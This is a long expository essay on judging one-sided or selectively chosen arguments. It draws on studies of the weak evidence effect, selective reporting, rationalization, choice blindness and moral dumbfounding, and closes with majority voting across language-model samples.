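Dismissing Oliver's arguments just because he is biased would be what philosophers call the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a claim because of where it came from. Lewis accepts that Oliver could be both biased and right, and gives Eleanor several reasons to keep talking to him, including the chance that she is wrong about his bias. Yudkowsky remarks that if the world's cleverest arguer says the sun is shining, it is still probably daytime.

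Mathematical proofs are the clearest case of arguments that can be judged without knowing how they were found. A mathematician may have wanted a theorem to be true for years, tried a hundred approaches and published only the one that worked. A reader who can check every step can ignore this history, because a false statement has no valid proof, however long someone searches for one.

Selection matters again if the reader can make mistakes. Suppose a careful reader overlooks the flaw in 2% of bad arguments. If the reader's mistakes are independent, someone who tries 50 bad arguments on them has a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted. An advocate who privately tests many arguments and publishes the most convincing one may therefore be selecting for flaws that are hard to notice.

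Most everyday arguments can be only partly checked. The colleague can confirm that the brushwork is stiff, but can't see how many innocent-looking features the dealer left out. Yudkowsky therefore thinks that one-sided arguments are most dangerous to people who are new to a subject. Someone who already knows the main arguments on both sides has little reason to suspect that an opponent is hiding more, and should count the opponent's facts as usual.

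Hearing from an advocate on each side, as courts do, can also recover the missing facts. Yudkowsky thinks this is almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are only two possible answers. How well it works depends on how much each advocate may present. If one lists all the suspicious features and the other lists all the innocent-looking ones, the colleague gets the full list of 20. If each may present only three, both will nearly always find three, and the ratio is still only 1.04. The same problem can arise when AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge.

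One objection in *Against the Bottom Line* is that people normally reach a conclusion by intuition, look for reasoning that supports it, and then check that reasoning. On this view, most of the harm happens during the checking, when people stop too early or look harder for replacements when an argument on their own side fails. This fairly describes how mathematicians and scientists often work. It is also compatible with Yudkowsky's main point, because what matters is whether the checking could have led the person to abandon the conclusion.

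### When a weak reason lowers belief

If people expect an advocate to give the best available reason, a weak reason suggests the advocate had nothing better. It can lower their confidence even though it slightly favours the conclusion. Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman called this drop in confidence the weak evidence effect, but they explained it differently.

In one experiment described by Brown University (2011), people estimated how likely it was that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. Those who first read that a bill offered buyers a $250 tax credit gave lower estimates than those who didn't, although other people who saw the sentence on its own rated it as a reason to expect more such cars. In two further experiments, participants could take $10 or bet on an event for a chance to win $30. One event was milk in a fridge spoiling by a certain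 date, and participants who learned that the power had been out for half an hour were less willing to bet on it.

The three psychologists think that people who read about one cause focus on it and forget the others. When asked about electric cars without any hint, people may think of petrol prices or better batteries, but those told about a tax credit think mostly about the credit. Forgetting the other causes would be an error, because the credit does not weaken them.

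*Damned by Faint Praise* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) studies cases where the drop is reasonable. (This is the psychologist Adam Harris, not the Harris who wrote about robustness.) Suppose James applies to study mathematics, and his maths teacher writes only that he is punctual and smartly dressed. The teacher knows how good James is at maths and would presumably have mentioned it if he were good. In their model, faint praise can lower a reader's belief that James is good at maths when the teacher is less likely to leave out his ability if he is good than if he isn't.

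Suppose the teacher would say nothing about ability for 20% of good mathematicians and 80% of poor ones. The silence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.25. If the praise for punctuality has a ratio of 1.2, the whole letter has a ratio of 0.3, and a reader who starts at 50% should drop to 23%. Suppose instead that the letter comes from a tutor who barely knows James and would be equally likely to say nothing about his ability whether he was good or poor. The letter then has a ratio of 1.2, and the reader should rise to 55%.

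Harris and colleagues tested these predictions by varying who wrote the letter. They gave 95 students James's application and asked them to rate, from 0 to 100, whether the university should accept him. The faint praise for his punctuality lowered ratings when it came from his maths teacher, but had no reliable effect when it came from the tutor. When the teacher had already called James a sharp and clever mathematician, the same remark raised ratings. The statistical evidence for a difference between teacher and tutor was fairly weak, but the three results together fit the model well.

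Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested the idea with a game. Two contestants see five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, and each shows one stick to a judge, who decides whether the average length of the five is more than 5 inches. One contestant wins if the judge says longer, and the other wins if the judge says shorter.

Suppose the first contestant wants the judge to say "longer" and shows a 6-inch stick. If each stick is equally likely to be any whole number of inches, and the contestant picked this one at random, the probability that the average is above 5 rises from 47% to 54%. If the contestant always shows the longest stick, the other four are no longer than 6 inches, and the probability instead falls to about 3%.

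Of the 723 participants, 485 had said beforehand that they expected contestants to show their strongest stick. When these participants saw weak evidence, their average rating fell to about 35 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The other participants' average stayed at 50. The first group's drop was much smaller than the calculation suggests, perhaps because they thought contestants would usually, but not always, choose strong evidence. Barnett and colleagues did not control what participants expected, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how attentive they were.

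Each explanation is probably right in some settings. In the game and the reference letter, speakers have an obvious reason to give their best evidence. People have less obvious reason to think that a researcher who mentions a power cut has searched for the best evidence that milk will spoil, so forgetting other causes seems more plausible there. Sloman also suggested that one could undermine an opponent by drawing attention to their weakest argument. This shouldn't work on an audience that knows who picked the argument, because its weakness is then no evidence about the opponent's other arguments.

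### Studies that succeed too often

Scientists can search selectively by leaving failed studies unpublished, or by trying several analyses and reporting the one that worked. An improbably high number of successes can be a sign of this. A study's power is the probability that it will produce a statistically significant result if there is a real effect of a given size. If five independent studies each have a power of 0.5, the chance that all five produce significant results is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, even if the effect is real.

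John Ioannidis and Thomas Trikalinos published a test based on this idea in 2007. It compares the number of significant results with the number expected from the studies' power. The psychologist Gregory Francis later applied a version of it to papers that reported several successful experiments, and argued that many of these papers were too successful to be believable.

Uri Simonsohn, another critic of weak research methods, objected that Francis had published critiques of the papers that failed the test without accounting for all the papers he might have tested. The critiques could therefore suffer from selective reporting too. Simonsohn also argued that everyone already knew that researchers leave some failures unpublished. Readers need to know whether the missing studies would change the conclusion, and the test does not show this. The test also usually requires estimating a study's power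 from its own results, which is unreliable with only a few studies.

The same set of published studies can be much stronger or weaker evidence depending on how many other studies went unpublished. Suppose each study has a 50% chance of success if the effect is real and a 5% chance if it isn't. If a team runs five studies and all succeed, the likelihood ratio is 100,000 in favor of the effect. If the team also had five unpublished failures, the ratio for the full record would be about 4,000, which is still strong evidence. With fifteen unpublished failures, it would be only 6.6.

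Flexible analysis weakens the evidence even if the team publishes every study. If trying several analyses raises the chance of success to 70% for real effects and 40% for non-existent ones, five successes out of five are only about 16 times as likely if the effect is real as if it is not.

Authors often support a result with robustness checks, which repeat the analysis under different assumptions. These checks are much weaker evidence if the authors chose which ones to report. Suppose a real effect passes each check with 90% probability and a fluke passes with 50%, independently. Passing five checks chosen in advance is then about 19 times as likely for a real effect as for a fluke. But an author who can run 20 checks and report only five successes will find five for more than 99% of flukes, so the reported successes are about equally likely either way. In practice, checks on the same data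 also tend to succeed or fail together, which makes them even weaker evidence.

### Deciding before seeing the result

One remedy is blind analysis, which physicists often use. Before a team analyses its measurements, a computer adds a secret number to them. The team decides which readings to discard, which corrections to make and when to stop looking for errors, and only then removes the secret number. Blinding helps because people tend to look harder for mistakes when a result surprises them. The colleague could do something similar by labelling samples from several paintings only with code numbers before sending them to the laboratory. However, blinding does not stop anyone from hiding the final result.

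Preregistration addresses that problem more directly. Researchers publish their hypothesis and planned analysis before they collect or examine the data, so readers can see whether the final paper matches the plan. Some journals also offer registered reports, where they accept a paper based on its plan and publish it whatever the result.

In 2021, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared standard psychology papers with registered reports. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the standard papers but only 44% of the registered reports. If half of the hypotheses in the standard papers were true, at least 92% of the false ones must have been supported too, so a favourable result had a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.09. If half of the hypotheses in the registered reports were also true, and 5% of the false ones were supported, a favourable result there had a likelihood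 ratio of about 17.

Selective reporting may not have caused the whole difference. Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier ideas, in which case more of their hypotheses would be false. Preregistration also can't fix a bad plan, and it helps only if readers check whether the researchers followed the plan.

### Trying every reasonable analysis

Even an honest plan contains choices that somebody else could reasonably have made differently. In a multiverse analysis, researchers run every combination of the reasonable choices they can think of and report all the results. Five choices with three options each give 243 analyses. If 240 of them support the conclusion, a lucky choice of analysis is no longer a plausible explanation. But all 240 use the same data, so they are not independent pieces of evidence, and a fault in the data would affect them all. The researchers still decide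 which options count as reasonable.

Many-analyst studies give the same data and question to several researchers, who each choose their own analysis. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) reports a project of this kind. For each of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018, at least five analysts reanalysed the data behind one claim. In total, 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses.

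About 74% of the reanalyses reached the same conclusion as the original study, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. Effect sizes matched less often, with only 34% of the estimates within 0.05 standard deviations of the original and 57% within 0.2. Every analyst agreed with the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims, and more than half did for 80. Results from experiments were more robust than those from observational studies. Analysts who rated themselves as more expert were no more likely to match the original result.

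The reanalyses also tended to find smaller effects, with a median of 0.35 standard deviations compared with 0.43 in the original studies. We would expect this if the original researchers had favoured analyses with larger effects, but Aczel and colleagues note that the new analysts may instead have favoured smaller ones, and some may have wanted to find something different. The project left out studies whose data were unavailable or whose original results it could not reproduce, so the wider literature may be less reliable than these figures suggest.

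Using many analysts helps less if they share a bias, or if each finds what they hoped to find. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, looked for the second problem in an earlier project in which 71 teams used the same data to study whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. The teams produced 1,253 estimates, and the researchers had stated their views on immigration policy beforehand. Borjas and Breznau reported that teams in favour of immigration found more positive effects on support than teams against it, mostly because the two groups had designed their analyses differently.

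The simple averages for the two groups differed only slightly. The difference became large and statistically significant only after Borjas and Breznau adjusted for other characteristics of the teams, especially their academic disciplines. They reported that the finding held in many robustness checks.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) dispute this in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*. They say that the way Borjas and Breznau coded disciplines effectively excluded four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis. Including those teams made the effect statistically insignificant. Auspurg and Brüderl also ran 84 versions of the analysis. According to a passage quoted in *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post about the dispute, the effect was significant in only three: Borjas and Breznau's preferred version and two of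 their robustness checks, which kept that version's main choices.

In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau deny that there was a coding error and say that nothing in the critique requires them to change their conclusions. But even if the coding was correct, a result that depends on how one classifies four teams is weak evidence of bias. The 81 insignificant results do not show that the researchers were unbiased either. They all come from the same 71 teams, few of which opposed immigration, so the analyses could easily have missed a real effect of moderate size.

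## What experiments show about reasons people give after deciding

The dispute over the 71 teams is hard to settle because nobody can rerun the project with the same researchers holding different opinions about immigration. Psychologists can come closer to such a test in the laboratory. They influence a choice in a way people don't notice, or secretly swap the choice afterwards, and then ask people to explain it. Because the psychologists know what happened, they can check whether the reasons fit.

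### Choices with a hidden cause

The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson reported several such studies in 1977. In one, interviewers in a shop asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. Shoppers chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but none mentioned its position. When the interviewer suggested that position might have mattered, nearly all denied it. In a similar survey, 378 people choosing among four different nightgowns also tended to prefer those on the right. The researchers discovered the position effect by accident, after failing to influence choices through the smell of the clothes.

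In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words and later answered simple questions. Learning the pair "ocean-moon", for instance, was meant to make them more likely to name Tide as a detergent. Across eight such questions, learning the relevant pair raised the share of students who gave the expected answer from 10% to 20%. Hardly anyone mentioned the word pairs when explaining their answers. Students instead said that Tide was the best-known brand, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

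Some of these explanations were probably correct. If 10% of students would have given the expected answer anyway, about half of those who gave it after learning the word pair didn't need the pair to think of it. Likewise, a quarter of shoppers would have picked the right-most stockings by chance, so a shopper who denied being swayed by position may have been right. The position effect appears only when we compare many shoppers, so no single shopper could have observed it.

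Stafford (2020) makes a related objection in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*. It is impossible to say which of four identical pairs of stockings is best, but it may be reasonable to give and defend an answer when asked. Failing to mention a cause also doesn't prove that a person has no access to it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have drawn the wrong lesson from the stocking study because they haven't identified what introspection should be able to reveal. These objections considerably weaken the study as evidence that people don't know their own reasons.

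An older experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe is harder to explain away. In 1931 Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to reach both at once. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier wandered around the room and casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third said the moving cord had helped. Some participants had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found useless. All of them credited that hint and denied that the moving cord had helped.

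Michael Gazzaniga's work with split-brain patients provides clearer evidence about individual choices. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of these patients' brains to treat epilepsy. In a test from the 1970s, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient known as P.S. two pictures at once. The left half of his brain received only a picture of a chicken claw, and the right half received only a snowy scene. When asked to point to related pictures, P.S. chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left, which the right half of the brain controls.

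The left half of P.S.'s brain, which produced most of his speech, had no information about the snow. When the researchers asked him about his choices, he readily explained that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. He wasn't lying, and his explanation would have satisfied anyone who didn't know about the snow. But as Stafford points out, such patients are exceptional. Their cases show that a person can confabulate fluently, but not how often people with intact brains do so.

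### Defending an answer one did not give

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues in Sweden tested ordinary people for choice blindness, the failure to notice that one has received something other than what one chose. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women, asked which woman they found more attractive, then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed immediately only about 13% of the time. Even counting later reports of suspicion, they detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Some gave reasons that fitted only the wrong photograph, such as liking the woman's earrings when the woman they had chosen wore none.

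Liking a face may not depend on reasons that people can put into words, so the same team tested moral and political opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate twelve statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half rated general principles, and the rest rated current issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

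The first page had a slip of paper lightly glued over some of the statements. When participants folded the page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back and exposed statements with the opposite meaning. The ratings stayed where they were, so someone who had strongly opposed monitoring e-mail now seemed to strongly support it. The experimenter asked each person to read out and explain three answers, including two to statements that had been reversed.

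People corrected slightly under half of the reversed answers, usually by saying that they must have misread the statement. But 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Three raters who didn't know the original answers read transcripts of these explanations and judged what each speaker believed. Their judgements matched the reversed answers about as well as they matched unaltered answers.

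Participants accepted reversals even on subjects about which they had real opinions. The accepted reversals moved an answer by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, and participants missed nearly a third of the reversals of the most extreme answers. But people with stronger views were more likely to notice a reversal, as were politically active people when the statements concerned current issues.

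Some participants may have gone along with the answer on the page to avoid embarrassment, although Hall and colleagues made corrections easy and later asked everyone several times whether anything had seemed odd. The reversals also count against the idea that moral opinions come from gut feelings, because the opposite opinion should have felt wrong. A fluent defence of an opinion is weak evidence that the speaker reached it by that reasoning, since many of these people could have defended either answer equally well.

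### Refuting the reasons one at a time

Choice blindness shows that people can give reasons for a conclusion they never reached. To find out whether a conclusion depends on its reasons, a researcher has to remove the reasons and see whether people still hold the conclusion. Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), in *Moral dumbfounding*, tried this by interviewing 31 American students. They defined moral dumbfounding as maintaining a judgement, stubbornly and with puzzlement, without supporting reasons.

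In their best-known story, an adult brother and sister, Julie and Mark, decide to have sex once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. In a second story, a woman eats a piece of a human body donated to her laboratory. The students could also drink juice into which the experimenter had dipped a sterilized cockroach, or accept two dollars for signing a paper that sold their soul, with a note saying it wasn't binding. For comparison, they discussed whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug to save his dying wife.

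The interviewer argued against whatever answer the student gave. Students who condemned the siblings, Julie and Mark, often mentioned inbreeding, and the interviewer reminded them of the contraception. The students then suggested that the pair would suffer emotionally, and the interviewer replied that the story ruled this out. Many eventually said something like "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong." The share who found the behaviour acceptable rose only from 20% to 32%.

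Lecture slides about the study, also titled *Moral Dumbfounding*, emphasize the comparison with Heinz. Twenty-three students said, 38 times in total, that Julie and Mark's behaviour was wrong but they couldn't say why. Only two students said this about Heinz. Having an interviewer argue with them was therefore not enough to leave students unable to give reasons. In a follow-up, a distracting task made people more dumbfounded without changing their judgements, which suggests that finding reasons takes effort that the judgement itself doesn't require.

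Haidt concluded that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions, such as a flash of disgust, and that people look for reasons afterwards. The idea became one of the most influential in moral psychology, although the experiment was small and never went through peer review.

In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) objected that the interviewer hadn't removed the reasons, because telling listeners that nobody came to harm doesn't make them believe it. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The average was 83 for the siblings keeping their secret, but only 25 for their relationship not suffering and 20 for nothing bad coming of it.

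The researchers then repeated the interview with 28 students, 21 of whom disapproved. None of the 21 changed their minds after hearing the counterargument. Seventeen withdrew at least one of their reasons, and 15 said at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. These students looked dumbfounded, but when asked what they actually believed, all 21 still expected the siblings' behaviour to have bad consequences. The interviewers pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, and all 17 agreed that they shouldn't have withdrawn their reasons. Most explained that they had felt under pressure, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if there were no harm.

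In a third study, Royzman and colleagues surveyed 53 students over several weeks. Only 14 both accepted that the siblings' behaviour was harmless and thought that breaking a moral norm for fun was wrong only if it harmed someone. Ten of these 14 had no objection to the siblings' behaviour, as one would expect if judgements follow reasons. The researchers interviewed the other four about the inconsistency. One changed her judgement, another changed her general principle, and a third said he had only been describing what society thinks. That left one person out of 53 dumbfounded.

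These results seriously weaken the original finding, but they don't show that expecting harm caused the disapproval. In the third study, students gave their verdict four weeks before saying whether they expected harm, so condemning the siblings might have led them to expect it. Royzman and colleagues accept this possibility, but reply that people who sincerely expect harm still have a reason to disapprove, whatever caused the expectation.

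McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, argue that agreeing with a reason is not the same as relying on it. In their example, Pat refuses to go swimming because it's too much effort. When John adds that a surfing competition will make the beach crowded, Pat says "Yeah exactly!" The crowd is another reason not to go, but it didn't lead to Pat's decision. Similarly, people who had condemned Julie and Mark on other grounds might agree that harm was likely once a researcher suggested it.

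The researchers tested this online with 110 people. Eighty-seven rated the siblings' behaviour as wrong before reading the counterarguments, and 86 did afterwards. Twenty chose the option that it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. When the researchers excluded everyone who agreed with a reason based on harm or on moral norms, as Royzman's team had done, 14 people remained and none was dumbfounded. When they excluded only people who had also given that reason in their own words, 52 remained and eight were dumbfounded.

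The stricter rule for excluding people seems fairer. Twelve of the 22 people who said there was nothing wrong with the behaviour had also agreed with a reason for thinking it wrong, so agreement clearly didn't determine their judgement. But the stricter rule could miss reasons that did influence people, because they don't always write down every one. Only eight of the 110 people in the sample (7%) were dumbfounded, and 68 said they could give a valid reason.

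In other studies, similar proportions of people admitted that they had no reason. *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017) reports 17% in interviews and 16% to 20% in two later computer tasks. *Just wrong?*, a 2023 study of non-Western samples, found that a story about sacrificing one person to save others produced the most dumbfounding in the Indian and Middle Eastern samples, while the cannibalism story produced the most in the Chinese sample. Dumbfounding therefore probably exists, but it is much less common than the original interviews suggested. It also isn't always irrational. For example, a person may remember that two medicines are dangerous together but have forgotten why.

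### One preference, several reasons

Ziva Kunda proposed one explanation of why people defend conclusions in this way. In 1990 she argued that people who want to believe something still try to justify it to an imagined neutral observer, and give up the belief if they can't. On her account, their wish affects which memories and rules they look for, without their noticing. In one of her experiments, people read that caffeine raises women's risk of a breast disease. Women who drank a lot of coffee were less convinced than women who drank little. Among men, who had nothing to fear, coffee drinking made no difference.

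This is called motivated reasoning. It doesn't fit the Julie and Mark case very well, because a student loses nothing by deciding that two fictional people did nothing wrong. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review, notes that most of Kunda's examples concern people's beliefs about themselves, such as how clever or healthy they are. But it also cites evidence that moral judgements can bias later reasoning even when people have no personal stake.

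In 2011, Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber explained the bias by arguing that reasoning evolved mainly to help people persuade others and evaluate what others tell them. An advocate benefits from finding arguments for one side, while a listener benefits from spotting bad ones. If they are right, people will scrutinize their own arguments less carefully than other people's.

Mercier tested this with Emmanuel Trouche, Johansson and Hall in 2016. Participants solved reasoning problems and explained their answers. Later they evaluated arguments presented as other people's, one of which was their own. More than half of those who didn't recognize it rejected it, and they were more likely to do so if their original answer had been wrong. They could evaluate the argument well, but had been less critical of it when they thought of it as theirs. The experiment suggests that a person with five reasons for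 a conclusion should ask somebody else to check them, though it doesn't show why reasoning evolved.

A preference can also change how strong each argument seems. Jonathan Baron's *Belief-Overkill in Political Judgments* studies what the political scientist Robert Jervis called belief overkill, the tendency to bring every consideration into line with a favoured conclusion. Jervis noticed that supporters of a ban on nuclear tests tended to believe that testing was a serious health risk, did little to improve weapons and increased international tension. Opponents of the ban tended to disagree with all three claims. But the health risks have nothing to do with the military benefits. If the three questions were unrelated, and people were equally likely to answer each one either way, all three answers would favour the same side for only a quarter of people.

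Baron asked 171 people to compare pairs of imaginary political candidates. The first candidate was always conservative on a moral issue, such as abortion, and liberal on one other issue, such as taxes. The second candidate held the opposite positions. Most people with typical party views should therefore have preferred a different candidate on each issue, but participants said that the two issues favoured different candidates only a third of the time.

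To check whether one issue was affecting people's judgement of the other, Baron compared each judgement with the same person's judgements about other pairs of candidates. The effect was small. Moving from one extreme to the other on the moral issue shifted judgement of the other issue by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, and the other issue had a much smaller effect on judgement of the moral issue. People occasionally treated a position they normally disliked as a point in a candidate's favour. When they strongly favoured one candidate, 83% of such reversals helped that candidate.

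A quarter of people saw a conflict on at most 7% of pages, while another quarter saw one on at least 56%. Those who rarely saw conflicts tended to show more belief overkill, after Baron allowed for how quickly they answered. So some people can say that a candidate is right about taxes and wrong about abortion, while others find reasons to agree with their preferred candidate about both.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, found a much larger effect. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. He was warm and enthusiastic in one version, and cold and intolerant in the other. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students denied that their overall opinion of him had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version reversed the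 cause and effect, saying that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less.

A student who disliked the cold teacher could therefore make three complaints about him that all came from his coldness. Because the complaints share this source of error, together they are only slightly stronger evidence than one. The art dealer's five reasons could have the same problem even if the dealer honestly reported every feature, because someone who dislikes the seller may see stiff brushwork where a neutral expert would see ordinary brushwork.

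People can change how they rate arguments even before they decide. Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001), in *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making*, asked students to rate separate arguments before and after they considered a complex legal case that involved all of them. As students worked through the case, their ratings shifted to fit together better. A judge who rates the arguments only at the end of a case may therefore overestimate how much the arguments independently agree. It would be better to rate each one separately, before learning which side it helps.

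### Whether philosophers are exempt

In 2012 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether people trained in argument do better. They gave puzzles to several hundred philosophers, along with other academics and members of the public. Some of the puzzles involved a runaway trolley that would kill five people. In one version a person can save the five by switching the trolley to a track where it will kill one person, and in another by pushing someone in front of it. Many people approve of switching but not of pushing.

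The order of the puzzles affected philosophers' judgements roughly as much as everyone else's. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. One was the doctrine of double effect, which says that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than causing the same harm as a side effect. A philosopher who rejected this principle might have given good arguments against it, but would have been more likely to accept it if the puzzles had come in a different order.

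Choosing a principle to fit one's judgements about particular cases is a normal method in philosophy, so this isn't necessarily rationalization. But the order of the cases has no bearing on whether the principle is true. In a second study, from 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman encouraged some participants to think about different versions of the puzzles before answering. This didn't reduce the effects of order or wording, and the effects were no smaller among participants who claimed expertise on the question or already had a stable opinion about it. Philosophical training may well help people avoid other mistakes, but these experiments give no reason to think it prevents this one.

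### When rationalization might be useful

Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, argues that rationalization can still be useful. Much of our behaviour comes from instincts, habits and social norms rather than from reasoning, and these often contain useful information because evolution or experience has shaped them. For example, a baby may pull back from a ledge by instinct, without believing that heights are dangerous. If the baby then invents that belief to explain the movement, the explanation is wrong because the belief didn't cause the movement, but the belief itself is true and can help with later decisions.

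On this view, people who change their beliefs to fit their behaviour are learning from it. Cushman cites an experiment in which people believed they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations, such as Greece and Thailand. They hadn't chosen, but they came to like the supposed choice more. Cushman claims that such changes are worth making on average, not that they are always improvements.

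Critics question both the benefit and the evidence. *Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020) argues that Cushman goes too far in inferring from the fact that rationalization evolved that rationalizations are mostly right. A habit that works in one setting may be useless in another. Sarnecka argues that rationalization sometimes helps by making beliefs less accurate, and that its main benefit may be to make people more predictable and therefore more attractive as partners.

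Stafford also points out that the measured effects are small. In the holiday experiment, the largest average change was about 0.07 points on a six-point scale. Two classic experiments from the 1950s produced larger changes, about 11% to 13% of the scale. In one, people rated household goods more highly after choosing them. But someone who chooses a toaster over a radio probably already liked the toaster slightly more, and an imprecise first rating may have missed this. In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that this alone can make ratings seem to move apart after a choice.

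The other classic experiment involved cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs. The theory predicts that people who freely choose to argue against their own view will change it more than people who have no choice. In 2024 David Vaidis, Willem Sleegers and colleagues tested this in 39 laboratories with nearly 4,900 participants by having students write essays against their own opinions. Writing the essays changed students' opinions, but having a choice made no clear difference.

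Even so, Cushman's argument is a useful correction to the idea that a conclusion is worthless if it came before its reasons. An art dealer who has handled thousands of paintings, and often learned later which were forged, may have reliable hunches. If such a hunch has a likelihood ratio of 4, it should raise a colleague's confidence in forgery from 20% to 50%. If the dealer then invents five reasons to explain the hunch, the colleague should stay at 50%. Treating the reasons as new evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.67, would wrongly raise that confidence to 93%.

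### Taking a reason away

People who reason and people who rationalize can give the same arguments, but the difference should show when one of the arguments fails. If the dealer's confidence rests on the three independent reasons that took the colleague from 20% to 87% in the first painting example, it should drop to 69% when the pigment turns out to be old, to 43% when the brushwork also proves normal, and back to 20% when the third reason fails too. If the dealer stays at 87% throughout, that confidence was based on something other than the three reasons.

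The dealer may be relying on a good reason they haven't mentioned, or may not believe the refutation. Suppose that rationalizers never change their minds, while reasoners do so 60% of the time when they accept that their reason has failed. If everyone accepts the refutation, a rationalizer is 2.5 times as likely as a reasoner to keep the same view. If only half of the reasoners accept it, the ratio is about 1.4, and if none of them do, it is 1. Since all 21 disapproving students in Royzman's interviews still expected bad consequences, their refusal to change their minds is almost no evidence of whether they were rationalizers or reasoners.

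People resist changing their minds about everyday issues as well as shocking stories. *Resistance to Position Change, Motivated Reasoning, and Polarization* (Stanley, Henne and colleagues, 2019) studied this resistance in 3,001 people, using five fairly uncontroversial political and social issues. But someone can keep the same position while reasonably losing confidence in it, for example by dropping from 95% to 70%. *Just wrong?* asked people after each of three counterarguments whether they still thought the behaviour was wrong and whether they had a reason. Also asking how confident they were, as a percentage, and whether they accepted the counterargument would better distinguish reasoners from rationalizers.

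Before the laboratory tests the pigment, the colleague should ask the dealer for every reason they suspect forgery, how confident they are, and how far that confidence would fall if the pigment proved to be old. If the dealer says it wouldn't fall at all, the dealer's verdict doesn't depend on the pigment.

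## Agreement among samples and models in AI ensembles

A language model, an AI system that produces text, can start each conversation with no memory of the others. A user can therefore ask it the same question fifty times without earlier answers influencing later ones, whereas a person would remember the first answer. The user can also put the question to several models. Ensembling means combining such answers into one. If the answers agree, the user has to decide how much confidence that agreement justifies.

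The best-known method for a single model is self-consistency, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022. The user asks the model to write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The user runs the same question many times, with the model choosing each word partly at random, so the chains differ. A program then takes the final answer from each chain, ignores the reasoning, and returns the most common answer. If nine of twenty chains end in 42, four end in 36, and the other seven each end in a different number, the program returns 42, even though most of the chains ended in something else.

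Self-consistency often improves accuracy. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy was 74.2% with a single chain of thought and 80.8% with self-consistency. On three other tests, the gain ranged from 0.8 to 6.7 percentage points.

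### What Condorcet's theorem requires

The usual argument for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of N voters independently picks the right one with a probability p above ½. The probability that the majority is right then approaches 1 as N grows. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, give a limit on how often the majority can be wrong:

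P(majority wrong) ≤ exp(−2N(p − ½)²)

If p, each voter's chance of being right, is 0.6, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. The lower limit guarantees only 87% for 101 voters. But if p is 0.4, a majority of 101 voters is wrong about 98% of the time.

Once the question is fixed, repeated samples from one model are independent of each other. But majority voting also assumes that the model is more likely than not to be right about each question, and that assumption fails. A model that is right 60% of the time on average might have a 60% chance on every question, in which case a majority vote of 101 samples would be right 98% of the time. Or it might have a 90% chance on five eighths of the questions and a 10% chance on the rest. The vote would then get nearly all of the first group right and nearly all of the second group wrong, raising accuracy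 only to 62.5%.

A user who can't tell which group a question is in should not treat the samples as conditionally independent. One wrong sample suggests that the question is in the second group, which makes another wrong sample more likely. Taking more samples gives a better estimate of the model's usual answer, but that answer may be wrong.

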